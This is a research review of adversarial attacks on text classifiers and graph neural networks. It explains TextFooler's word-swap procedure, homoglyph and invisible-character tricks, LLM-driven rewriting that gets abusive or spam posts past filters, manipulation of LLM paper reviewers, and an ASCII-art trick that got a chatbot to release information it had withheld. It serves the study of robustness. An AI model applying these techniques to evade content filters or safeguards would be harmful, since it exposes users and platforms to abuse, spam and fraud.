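# How feasible are adversarial attacks on language models and graph neural networks?

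## What is an adversarial attack on text or on a graph, and what would make one feasible?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine learning model err by changing the input it is given or the examples it learns from. Spam filters were early targets, with demonstrations dating to 2004 according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Most research then focused on images, and work on text and graphs borrowed its methods and many of its assumptions, some of which don't suit text or graphs well.

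### Two models and how they reach an answer

A common example for text is a message filter, which labels an email or post as, say, spam or legitimate. Software first splits the message into words or characters and replaces each with a list of numbers. A neural network, now often a language model (a network that has learned to predict text), turns those lists into a score for each label. The large language models behind chatbots take in text in much the same way but produce sentences instead of a label.

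A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them, such as accounts and the payments between them, or people and their friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) can label the nodes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao et al., 2022) lists detecting fraud in transaction networks and predicting social media users' attributes among the uses of GNNs.

The GNN starts from each account's features, a list of numbers that might hold the account's age and its usual payment size. It then works in rounds, or layers. In each round it gathers the lists of an account's neighbours, condenses them into one (by averaging, for instance) and merges the result with the account's own list, using weights that it learned in training. After one round an account's list reflects its direct neighbours; after two it also reflects the neighbours' neighbours. A simple classifier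 reads the label off the final list. In the graph convolutional network, one of the most popular designs, a round comes down to one line of algebra:

H⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ( Ã H⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᵏ⁾ )

Each row of H⁽ᵏ⁾ holds one account's list after round k. The table Ã records the links between accounts, plus a link from each account to itself, with each link scaled down according to the degree (the number of links) of the accounts at its two ends. W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. An attacker can therefore change the label the model gives an account without changing the account's own features, because a new link to the account or to one of its neighbours changes the numbers that go into its list.

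### The attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer, even though the right answer has not changed. If a spammer rewrites an advertisement until it is an ordinary letter, the result is not an adversarial example, because the filter is right to let it through.

The same statement of the problem covers both domains. Call the original input x, its correct answer y and the model f. The attacker wants an altered input x′ that meets three conditions:

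- the model errs: f(x′) ≠ y;
- the difference between x and x′ stays within a budget Δ, the number of changes the attacker may make;
- the correct answer to x′ is still y.

| | Message filter | Network of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | one character or word | one link, or one feature of a node |
| Budget | number of words replaced | number of links or accounts added or removed |
| Model's answer | "spam" becomes "legitimate" | "fraudulent" becomes "honest" |
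| Correct answer | the message is still spam | the account still belongs to a fraudster |

In a study, the researcher sets the budget, but in a real attack it depends on the attacker's money and time and on what the attacker controls. Attack programs usually search for x′ by increasing the model's loss, which measures how far its answer is from the correct one. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the graph version as a search within the budget for the altered graph that increases the loss most.

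An alteration to an input is valid if it leaves the right answer unchanged. Software can count the changes and record the model's answer, but it can't look up the right answer to an altered input, so validity has to be checked separately. Human readers can judge an altered message, but altered graphs are harder to check. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that in some mathematical problems on graphs one can calculate how a change affects the correct answer, while for node labels the relationship is much vaguer. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) used artificial graphs, where the right answers follow from how the researchers built them, and found that commonly used budgets often allow changes that also alter the right answer.

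### When the attack happens, and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data the model trains on. The model f stays fixed during evasion, but in poisoning it depends on what the attacker has planted, so the attacker has to predict what the model will learn from it. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) therefore treats poisoning as the harder of the two. For poisoning, researchers have either reused changes computed for evasion, hoping they would still work after training, or carried their calculations back through the training procedure.

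The boundary is less firm on graphs, since an operator may train a model on the same network whose accounts it labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) concluded that evasion is unrealistic in that setting, because the operator has to retrain the model on the altered graph. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) finds evasion easier to launch from the attacker's side, because sending friend requests from bots to chosen Facebook users takes less effort than gaining access to Facebook's training model. The two positions are compatible, because a fake friendship is an evasion attack until the operator next retrains on the network, when it becomes training data.

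Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters and training data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that analysts assume this much knowledge mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, as any customer of an online service can, and they consider these attacks the most practical. They call everything in between gray-box. For graphs, an important case is an attacker who knows the data (the network and the accounts' features) but not the model.

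An attacker who lacks full access to the target can build or download a surrogate model, prepare the attack on it with full knowledge of that model, and then try the attack on the target. If it works there too, the attack transfers. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training their own model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration, not an attack in the wild.

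An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Claims that a defence is safe are weak if it has been tested only against older, known attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that defeated 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to them.

### Why images are a misleading guide

Every pixel in a digital photograph is a number, which an attacker can change by almost any amount. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes one standard method. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the model's loss, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it. The picture looks the same to a person, but the effects of thousands of tiny changes add up inside the model.

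Text and graphs have no equivalent of ε because the attacker can only make whole changes to them. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine", and if the attacker slightly shifts the list of numbers that represents a word, the new list may not match any word. Similarly, a link in a graph is either present or absent, which the table records as a 1 or a 0.

Zhang and colleagues point out that people easily notice an altered character or word in a text, and that a spelling or grammar checker may correct it before the model receives the text. They add that a single change can overturn the meaning. Removing a negation, for example, flips a sentence's sentiment, whereas changing individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Keeping a change unnoticeable and the right answer the same therefore takes almost no effort with images but is harder with text, and only experiments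 with human readers can measure how often attacks on text achieve both.

"Invisible to the eye" has no clear meaning for a graph, because nobody can take in a network of a million accounts at a glance. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* raised this problem in 2018 and proposed counting a change as unnoticeable if it preserves important statistical characteristics of the data. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) adds that numerical limits like those used for images cannot determine whether a change is unnoticeable, because they are only weakly related to the information a model needs to label a node. For example, a limit on the number of links counts every link equally, even though one may decide the label and another may have no effect.

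### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

The requirement that changes be small also came from work on images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which attackers would need to meet it. They sorted attackers by what they may submit. The most constrained may alter a given input only in ways that no human can detect. Others must preserve the content of a given input, submit something that looks unsuspicious, or deliver a particular payload in any form they like. The least constrained can submit anything. For each kind of attacker, they looked for a real product or service that somebody would want to attack under those rules.

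The researchers easily found examples for most of the categories. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to keep the fight watchable, but they can crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past copyright detectors, and their viewers put up with it. A spammer writes the message from scratch and needs only the advertisement to arrive. A thief with a stolen phone can present anything to its face recognition. The researchers found no compelling case that required undetectable changes. Subtlety may give an attacker deniability or more time before anyone notices, but an attacker who can't manage it can often go ahead without it.

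They also tested a respected defence for images of handwritten digits against attacks it was not designed to resist. The defence had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by only a limited amount. When they altered the background freely and left the digit legible, its accuracy fell to zero. Without any knowledge of the model, they could cause an error by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries.

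Failing to find examples in 2018 does not prove that none exist, and most of the cases concern images. Still, the conclusion has some support from practice. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), after examining, with full access, deployed systems that had millions of users. The best counter-argument comes from Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, who gives his separate view in it. He argues that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. A computed attack can have all of these properties, and an attacker can reuse it.

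An attack on text or a graph can succeed even if the alteration is easy to notice. Gilmer and colleagues recall that spammers misspelled telltale words to get past filters, though every recipient could see the misspellings. More recently, Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that withheld information when a forbidden word appeared in plain type but gave it when the word was drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters. Anyone would notice the drawing, but the attack only had to get past the chatbot. An adversarial attack may still not be worth the effort if the attacker has an easier option. Gilmer and colleagues observe that instead of crafting stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, an attacker can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and always works.

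### Five questions that decide feasibility

A practical attack must therefore meet all of the following criteria, not just succeed against a model in a laboratory.

- Can the attacker make the change? A spammer controls every word of his message. A fraudster controls his own accounts and has little say over the links between other people's. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* cautions that many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite arbitrary links that a real adversary may not have. A computed change is realisable if the attacker can carry it out in the real system, and not only in the model's input numbers.
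- Does it work on the real model? The attacker may have rehearsed on a surrogate, and the target usually sits among other software. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component thoroughly. Failed attempts can be costly too: a social media site might ban a user the first time he tries to upload prohibited material.
- Does it survive inspection? This depends on who is looking. Altered text is natural if readers take it to be written by a person and not tampered with, which matters a great deal where a moderator reads the message and hardly at all where only software does. On a graph the inspector is more likely to be a program that checks for unusual patterns.
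- Does it still serve the attacker's purpose? The spam still has to sell something and the fraudster's account still has to move money. Changes that fool the model but spoil the advertisement gain him nothing.
- Is it cheaper than the alternatives? Security engineers speak of the work factor, the effort that a system forces on whoever attacks it, and Evtimov and colleagues recommend weighing that effort against what the attacker stands to gain. A spammer can write a new message and a fraudster can open a new account. Vassilev and colleagues report that phishers who got past one commercial detector had cropped, masked or blurred their images, with no sign of the optimisation methods that fill the research literature.

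## Does text with swapped words keep its meaning and escape a reader's notice?

Replacing words with near-synonyms seems the surest way to alter a text without alarming a reader, because a swapped word, unlike a misspelling, may look like the author's choice. Researchers have written many programs that attack this way, and usually claim that the altered text is valid and natural. The main example here is TextFooler, because most of the later studies tested it.

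### How TextFooler chooses its words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for a black-box attacker who sees the label the target model gives a text and the model's confidence in that label. Suppose the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the attacker wants it to label a negative review positive. TextFooler then takes four steps.

1. It ranks the words by influence. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened review and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. The importance of a word w in a text X with the correct label Y is

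   I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

   where F_Y is the model's score for that label. If the deletion alone flips the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score. It then discards words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would wreck the grammar.
2. It proposes substitutes for the most important word. For this it uses a table that represents every word as a list of numbers, built so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.
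3. It filters the substitutes. It keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word and tries each of them in the sentence. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers, then compares the new sentence with the old one, and the program drops any substitute that scores below a set threshold.
4. It submits the remaining versions to the target. If any of them flips the label, the program picks the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and returns to step 2 with the next word on the list.

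Nobody reads the text before it counts as a success, so its validity depends entirely on the similarity scores and the part-of-speech check.

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In film reviews of about 20 words, TextFooler replaced 16.7% of the words, and BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. In longer reviews averaging 215 words, it replaced only 6.1% of the words, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack took an average of 166 queries for each short review and 1,134 for each long one. Texts prepared against one model mostly failed against others, which still labelled between 75% and 90% of the altered long reviews correctly.

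The fake news result matters most to a real attacker. Accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 19.3%. But Jin and colleagues noticed that it was easy to make the model take a real article for a fake one and much harder to make it take a fake article for a real one, which is what anyone spreading false stories needs to do.

Two native English speakers per task judged the quality of 100 altered film reviews mixed with originals. The labels they gave to an original and its altered version agreed in 92% of cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the grammar of the altered reviews at 4.01 and that of the originals at 4.22. In a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the labels agreed in 85% of cases.

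Jin and colleagues also reported failures. In a sentence about a man who "shows" ransom money to another, the attack replaced "shows" with "testify". It also changed a statement that a kid is running to say that a girl is running, which was invalid because the sentence before it implied the first statement but not the second.

### Are the substitutes synonyms?

The mistake with "testify" is typical of how these programs choose substitutes, according to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022). The paper first examines PWWS, which takes substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. PWWS ignores the senses and pools all of a word's synonyms. It might therefore change "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it", because "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in a different sense. Among 26,600 replacements in altered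 news items, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% belonged to another sense. Most of the remainder were other forms of the same word, such as a verb turned into a noun.

The table of word similarities that TextFooler uses was no better as a source of synonyms. Chiang and Lee drew 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced and looked them up in WordNet. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, about one was a synonym in the wrong sense, and 27 had no listed relation to the original word. Other attacks use a language model to fill the gap where the word stood. This method supplied even fewer synonyms, because a word can fit the gap and still mean something else. In most reviews, for example, "good" and "bad" fit the same gap.

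Good filters could make up for a poor list of candidates, so Chiang and Lee tested the filters too. Word similarity weeded out antonyms and random words, but it scored only 0.627 at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong sense, on a measure where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The sentence encoder was even less useful. After they replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words, its similarity to the original stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set the threshold at 0.85 or lower. Sentences with antonyms scored about as high as sentences with synonyms. An open-source grammar checker used in one attack also missed most of the errors they planted. They broke an average of 4.37 verbs per text, and it reported an average of 0.97 mistakes.

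These figures come from a dictionary, WordNet, without human raters. WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute, and a word on the list of 30 candidates may not end up in the text. Chiang and Lee reply that a word that isn't even a listed synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning. That is reasonable, but an attacker may only need the correct answer to stay the same, which can happen even if the text's meaning changes somewhat.

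### Preserving the meaning and preserving the answer

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), John Morris and colleagues showed altered texts to human readers and found that the meaning often changed. Morris and colleagues proposed raising the similarity thresholds to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, according to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021). Attacks succeed far less often under such strict thresholds, according to *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). Chiang and Lee also observed that the version of TextFooler with stricter thresholds often just puts verbs into the wrong form, because different forms of one word score higher on similarity than true synonyms do.

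Hauser and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks preserve the meaning. For each of four attacks on BERT, they showed crowdworkers 100 replacements as bare word pairs and another 100 with the surrounding words. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree") when the workers saw the context. For BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model, the figure was 3%.

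A text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues count it as preserved only if every one of them passes. If q is the share of replacements that pass and p(i) is the share of attacked texts with i replacements, then

share preserved ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

With q at 0.24, a text with one replaced word has a 24% chance of passing, which falls to under 6% with two replacements and a little over 1% with three. TextFooler replaces about nine words in an average news item, so nearly all the texts that pass are ones where it needed to replace only one or two. The estimated share that pass is around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, with the other two attacks in between. The claim that 96% to 99% of such attacks fail to preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

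The claim therefore rests on a calculation, not a count of whole texts. The calculation treats the replacements in a text as independent of one another, though Hauser and colleagues argue that this favors the attacks, if anything. The raters' judgments are also open to some doubt. In a trial run, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, and the researchers had to add an explanation and an example. Still, Hauser and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why attacks get much better ratings from their inventors. People who compare two long texts that differ in a few words tend to call them similar without examining the differences.

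More importantly, Hauser's test is stricter than validity, which requires only that the right answer stays the same. In one film review that Mozes and colleagues reproduce, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". The words are far from synonyms, so the replacement would fail Hauser's test. But the rest of the review was so scathing that independent readers still gave it the most negative rating available, and they found it fairly natural. The model classified it as positive. The altered review is therefore a valid adversarial example, and someone who wanted to get a hostile review past an automatic filter could use it.

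Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in how TextFooler applies its rules. It compares each new version of the text with the previous version, so small changes that each pass the check can add up to a large departure from the original. When they made the program compare every version with the original, its success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on customer reviews. Moderately higher similarity thresholds lowered the rates further, to 8% and 11%. Even an 8% success rate may be enough for a spammer who can prepare a hundred versions of an advertisement.

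Finally, to defend against the attacks, Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts in which they had replaced up to 40% of the words with random near neighbours. Their system also makes eight versions of each new text in the same way and adds up the model's scores for all eight. TextFooler's success rate fell below 5% on both kinds of text, and accuracy on unaltered text dropped by less than one percentage point. The other attacks also fell below 5%, but only after the researchers had imposed a minimum word similarity, which had already weakened those attacks a good deal.

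All of the attacks in this test targeted the model without the random versions. An adaptive attacker would query the complete system and look for changes that survive the random exchanges. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be hard because the exchanges obscure which words matter, but they leave the question to future work. Their result shows that existing altered texts are fragile, but it is weaker evidence about what an adaptive attacker could produce.

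### What 378 readers made of nine attacks

Most researchers who devised word-swapping attacks had asked very few people to judge the altered text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) found six earlier papers that checked both validity and naturalness, five of them with fewer than ten participants. Morris and colleagues had ten. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults, some through professional and university networks and the rest through a paid survey platform, and showed them texts from nine attacks.

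All the texts were short reviews of films or services, and the altered ones had each already fooled a model. In the first part of the questionnaire, every participant saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time in random order. The originals were not the sources of the altered texts, so participants could not compare two versions of the same text. They labelled each text as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. In later parts, they learned how many words differed and then saw the altered text next to its original.

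Participants correctly labeled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected a computer's involvement in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. In the altered texts they suspected, they picked out 45% of the changed words.

The attacks increased readers' disagreement with the official labels by about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class, and they treat this whole figure as the effect of the attacks. But readers also disagreed with the official label for 11% of the unaltered texts.

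An attack that has to get past a human reader must produce text that is valid and unsuspected at once. If the two properties were independent, the share of altered texts with both would be

0.7186 × (1 − 0.6033) ≈ 0.285, or 28.5%.

The same calculation for the originals gives 69.8%, so by this measure well over half of the texts that would otherwise pass fail once they are altered. The two properties are probably not independent, because garbled text is likely to be both misread and suspected. That would raise the share of texts with neither fault. Given the published percentages, this share could be anywhere from 11.5%, if the faults overlap as little as possible, to 39.7%, if they overlap as much as possible. Even the upper figure is well below the success rates that the attacks' inventors report from tests on models alone.

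The nine attacks differ widely. The last column of the table gives the result of the same multiplication for each one, using the percentages from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Readers give the correct label | Readers suspect a computer | Valid and unsuspected, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 45% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 36% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 33% |
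| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 31% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 27% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 26% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 24% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 20% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 28.5% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | 69.8% |

Readers labelled texts altered by FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler correctly at a rate not significantly different from that for the originals, but they noticed something odd about the altered texts. BAE and CLARE use a language model to choose words that suit the context. Their texts arouse less suspicion than most, but readers labelled them correctly only 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Words chosen to fit the context often change the correct label, so the model that was supposedly fooled may have been right.

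TextFooler's 86% and the 4% that Hauser and colleagues calculated can both be correct, because most of TextFooler's altered texts no longer mean exactly what the originals did, but most still express the same overall opinion.

### How far the conditions of the test shaped the result

The 60% probably overstates how often an ordinary reader would notice swapped words. Participants were told at the start of the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some of the words, and half of the texts were altered. Someone scrolling through reviews gets no such warning and is reading for another purpose. Participants also suspected 21% of the genuine texts, which shows how much doubt the warning alone could raise.

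A moderator who expects manipulation would flag mostly genuine messages if altered ones are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is altered and the moderator is as suspicious as the participants were. He would have a 60% chance of flagging the altered message, but he would also flag about 214 genuine ones. A vague sense that the wording is odd therefore isn't enough to act on, unless altered messages are common or he has other evidence about the sender.

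The size of the alterations also put the attacks at a disadvantage in this test. Dyrmishi and colleagues meant to spread the texts evenly across bands of five percentage points, up to 40% of words altered, though they noted that real attacks might be distributed differently. In practice large alterations dominated, with 27% of the answers in the first part concerning texts in the top band and 7% concerning texts in the bottom one. More than three quarters of the answers about TextFooler concerned texts with over 20% of their words replaced, although the program had replaced an average of 17% or less against BERT on each of the three kinds of review in the study. Suspicion rose with the number of altered words, so a typical TextFooler text should raise less suspicion than the table suggests. The share of correct labels did not depend on the size of the alteration, so that result is more reliable.

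No text had more than 50 words. Figures from Jin and colleagues show that an attacker usually has to change a smaller fraction of a longer text. The untouched sentences also help the reader recover the intended opinion. Mozes and colleagues used film reviews without that limit, and independent readers found that 93% of TextFooler's successful texts kept their sentiment, several points more than on the short texts.

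Testing on reviews, however, favoured the attacks, because a review usually states its opinion several times and can stay negative after a word or two changes. A false news story or a fraudulent invoice depends on particular names, sums and claims, and a near-synonym in the wrong place can spoil it. Jin and colleagues found lower agreement when readers had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, which is consistent with this. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest repeating their test with more formal writing, such as journalism.

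Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", hardly more than for the originals. The same people gave both ratings, so suspicion of a text may have lowered its clarity rating. Still, the figures suggest that readers react less to substituted words than to the confusion that clumsy substitutions cause, and that a better attack would have to keep the text clear.

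### People as attackers

A person who understands the text might choose replacement words better than a program does. Mozes and colleagues tested this with 43 crowdworkers, who attacked a sentiment model based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They could replace single words in a film review but not add or delete any, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After every change, they saw the model's new prediction, with the words that influenced it most highlighted. A separate group then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the resulting texts and of texts altered by four programs, without knowing what had to stay the same.

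| Attacker | Fooled the model | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Average queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People needed very few attempts, which would matter if a website blocked users after a handful of rejected posts. But the count leaves out the queries the system needed for the highlighting, roughly one for every word in the review. The participants also failed more often than TextFooler, and their successful attacks changed the text's sentiment far more often. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of reviews turned into valid adversarial examples, about 28% for the participants and about 92% for TextFooler. The true shares may differ somewhat because the analysis left out texts that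 readers rated as exactly neutral.

Among the texts that fooled the model and kept their sentiment, naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between those made by people and those made by any of the programs. Experts in language processing who tried the task fooled the model even less often than the crowdworkers had. The study thus offers only limited support for the idea that good word swaps are easy to find by hand.

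The preparatory exercises suggest that the rules are a source of the difficulty. Participants fooled the model with 86% of the reviews when they could replace words without preserving meaning or grammar, and with 80% when they wrote deceptive reviews from scratch. Nobody analysed whether those texts were valid, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 49% that participants achieved under the full rules. But they fit Gilmer and colleagues' observation that spammers usually write their own messages. Spammers have no reason to follow a rule against rephrasing sentences, and Mozes and colleagues themselves suggest that research should move from single words to phrases.

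### Long documents and fluent rewriting

Word swaps have a better chance of escaping notice in a document of several thousand words. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) considered authors who alter a scientific paper because they expect a referee to give it to a language model. An author controls every word, so the attack is easy. The researchers tested GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1 as referees on several hundred papers submitted to a machine learning conference.

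A paper is too long to search word by word, so the method first has the model review the original. It then finds passages whose wording the review repeats and tries alterations only there. When TextFooler generated the alterations, between 85% and 92% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that inserted typing errors or changed the style of sentences did about as well, and all the attacks needed fewer than 70 queries per paper on average.

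An attack only had to raise a paper's total score by one point to count as a success, though, and the model scored each paper on eight aspects, such as originality and soundness. TextFooler raised the total by an average of 3.0 to 4.7 points, or roughly half a point per aspect on a scale that might run from 1 to 10. That could be enough to get a borderline paper accepted, but not a bad one. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the method keeps the best of around fifty attempts. If a model's scores vary a little from one version of a paper to the next, the best of fifty will look good even when no single change has much effect. Lin and colleagues found that scores were significantly higher after the attack, but that doesn't rule out luck.

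Lin and colleagues also asked participants to identify the attacked papers and then locate the altered paragraphs. They conclude that the alterations escape human notice. One would expect this in such long documents, since a few odd words among thousands are easy to overlook or attribute to hasty writing. The conclusion is compatible with the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose participants had at most 50 words to inspect and often found a fifth or more of them changed.

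Language models can also write the altered text. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, divided the work among several copies of a model. One explains why the target gave its label, another turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, and a third carries them out. A fourth scores how closely the result matches the original's meaning. If the target isn't fooled or the score is too low, the copies receive that feedback and try again, for up to eight attempts in all. The attacker needs only the target's label, not the confidence scores that TextFooler relies on.

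This method succeeded against GPT-4o with 97% of hateful or offensive posts, 75% of toxic comments, 65% of false political statements and 52% of spam text messages. It cost an average of seven cents per text, or about fourteen cents per successful spam message. When GPT-4o rewrote the texts to attack Llama-3-70B, the method succeeded with about half of the spam messages and 93% of the hateful posts.

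Rewriting whole sentences avoids the awkward single words that made older attacks noticeable, but it makes it harder to judge whether the text has kept its meaning. A model that rewrites a hateful post until a filter accepts it may also remove the hatred. The success rates depend on a language model to catch such cases, and it can miss them. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a simpler version of the method fooled the filter with 74% of the spam text messages, but Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that many were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. The judge had still scored them as highly similar, so the success rate doesn't show how many would still work as spam. They recommend GPT-4o as the judge instead, because its scores were more stable.

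Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals, but the experiments described here don't show whether fluent rewriting closes that gap. Lin and colleagues tested people on long papers with older kinds of alteration, and the success rates for rewritten text rely on a model to assess its meaning. Suspicion was low for very clear texts, which is some reason to expect fluent rewriting to narrow the gap. Testing this would require a questionnaire like Dyrmishi's, in which hundreds of readers judge whether each rewritten text is still spam or abuse and whether a person wrote it.

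## When does it not matter that a text looks altered?

Looking altered is a problem only if the attacker needs the reader's trust. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that someone who posts abuse wants it to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't mind if it looks tampered with. They therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes and good grammar.

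Attackers do not need to worry about a text looking altered in three situations. The reader may notice the change but not care, as with a misspelled insult. The change may not show on the screen. Or no person may read the text, because it is meant for a search engine or another program.

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), however, keeps the older requirement that people can't easily notice an attack. Zhang and colleagues noted that readers and grammar checkers easily spot misspellings, and they accepted misspelling attacks only as a way to make models more robust. Chen and colleagues agree that small changes matter when altered texts are used for training. They also concede that spam and fake news get more responses when they are fluent. A phishing email can fail because the recipient has learned to treat odd spelling as a warning.

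### How one word reaches the model

A computer stores each character of text as a number. In Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's scripts, the Latin letter "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is 1072. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads, by matching the characters against a fixed list of words and word fragments.

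Take the word "coward". If it is on the tokenizer's list, it becomes a single token, which the model has met in many insulting sentences. Three kinds of change can prevent this:

- A misspelling such as "cowrad" is probably not on the list. The tokenizer might cut it into "cow" and "rad", neither of which is an insult.
- With a Cyrillic letter in place of the "a", the word looks right on the screen but no longer matches the list. The tokenizer breaks it into unusual fragments or replaces it with a placeholder for unknown text.
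- An invisible character in the middle of the word can split it in two. Unicode contains several such characters for formatting, for example to control whether neighbouring letters join up.

The reader still sees "coward" or something close to it, but the model doesn't receive the token it learned to associate with abuse. It may recover the meaning anyway if its training data contained enough similar spellings.

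### Visible changes that readers tolerate

Chen and colleagues wrote ROCKET, a program that imitates how people get posts past a filter. It makes small random misspellings and adds harmless, unrelated words. Unlike most research attacks, it receives only the filter's decision to accept or reject a text, not its confidence score. They tested ROCKET and several older attacks under this condition against BERT-based filters, using two datasets for each of five tasks.

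| Task | ROCKET's success | ROCKET's average queries | TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 72% and 64% | 19 and 79 | 10% and 13% |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 85% and 82% | 21 and 53 | 24% and 17% |
| Fake reviews | 39% and 97% | 219 and 37 | 9% and 18% |
| Unreliable or satirical news | 7% and 4% | 300 and 324 | 0.4% and 3% |
| Spam email | 1% and 7% | 60 and 57 | 0.2% and 0.1% |

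Three annotators per text then judged whether the harmful meaning had survived, on a scale from 0 (lost) to 2 (fully preserved). For abusive posts, ROCKET averaged 1.98, while the word-swapping attacks TextFooler and BERT-Attack averaged 0.87 and 0.35. Those two chose substitutes to keep the text inconspicuous, and often removed the abuse as a result. The annotators saw each altered text alongside its original, which makes a garbled insult easier to recognise, but this helped all the attacks.

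To succeed with abusive posts, ROCKET added 180 harmless words to each one, although the posts in one of the two datasets were tweets averaging 14 words. The additions come to more than 1,000 characters, far too many for a platform that limits posts to 280. DeepWordBug, an older program that only misspells words instead of adding them, fooled the filter with 56% of the tweets. A more aggressive setting raised this to 85% but preserved less of the meaning, with the average score for abusive posts falling from 1.45 to 1.03.

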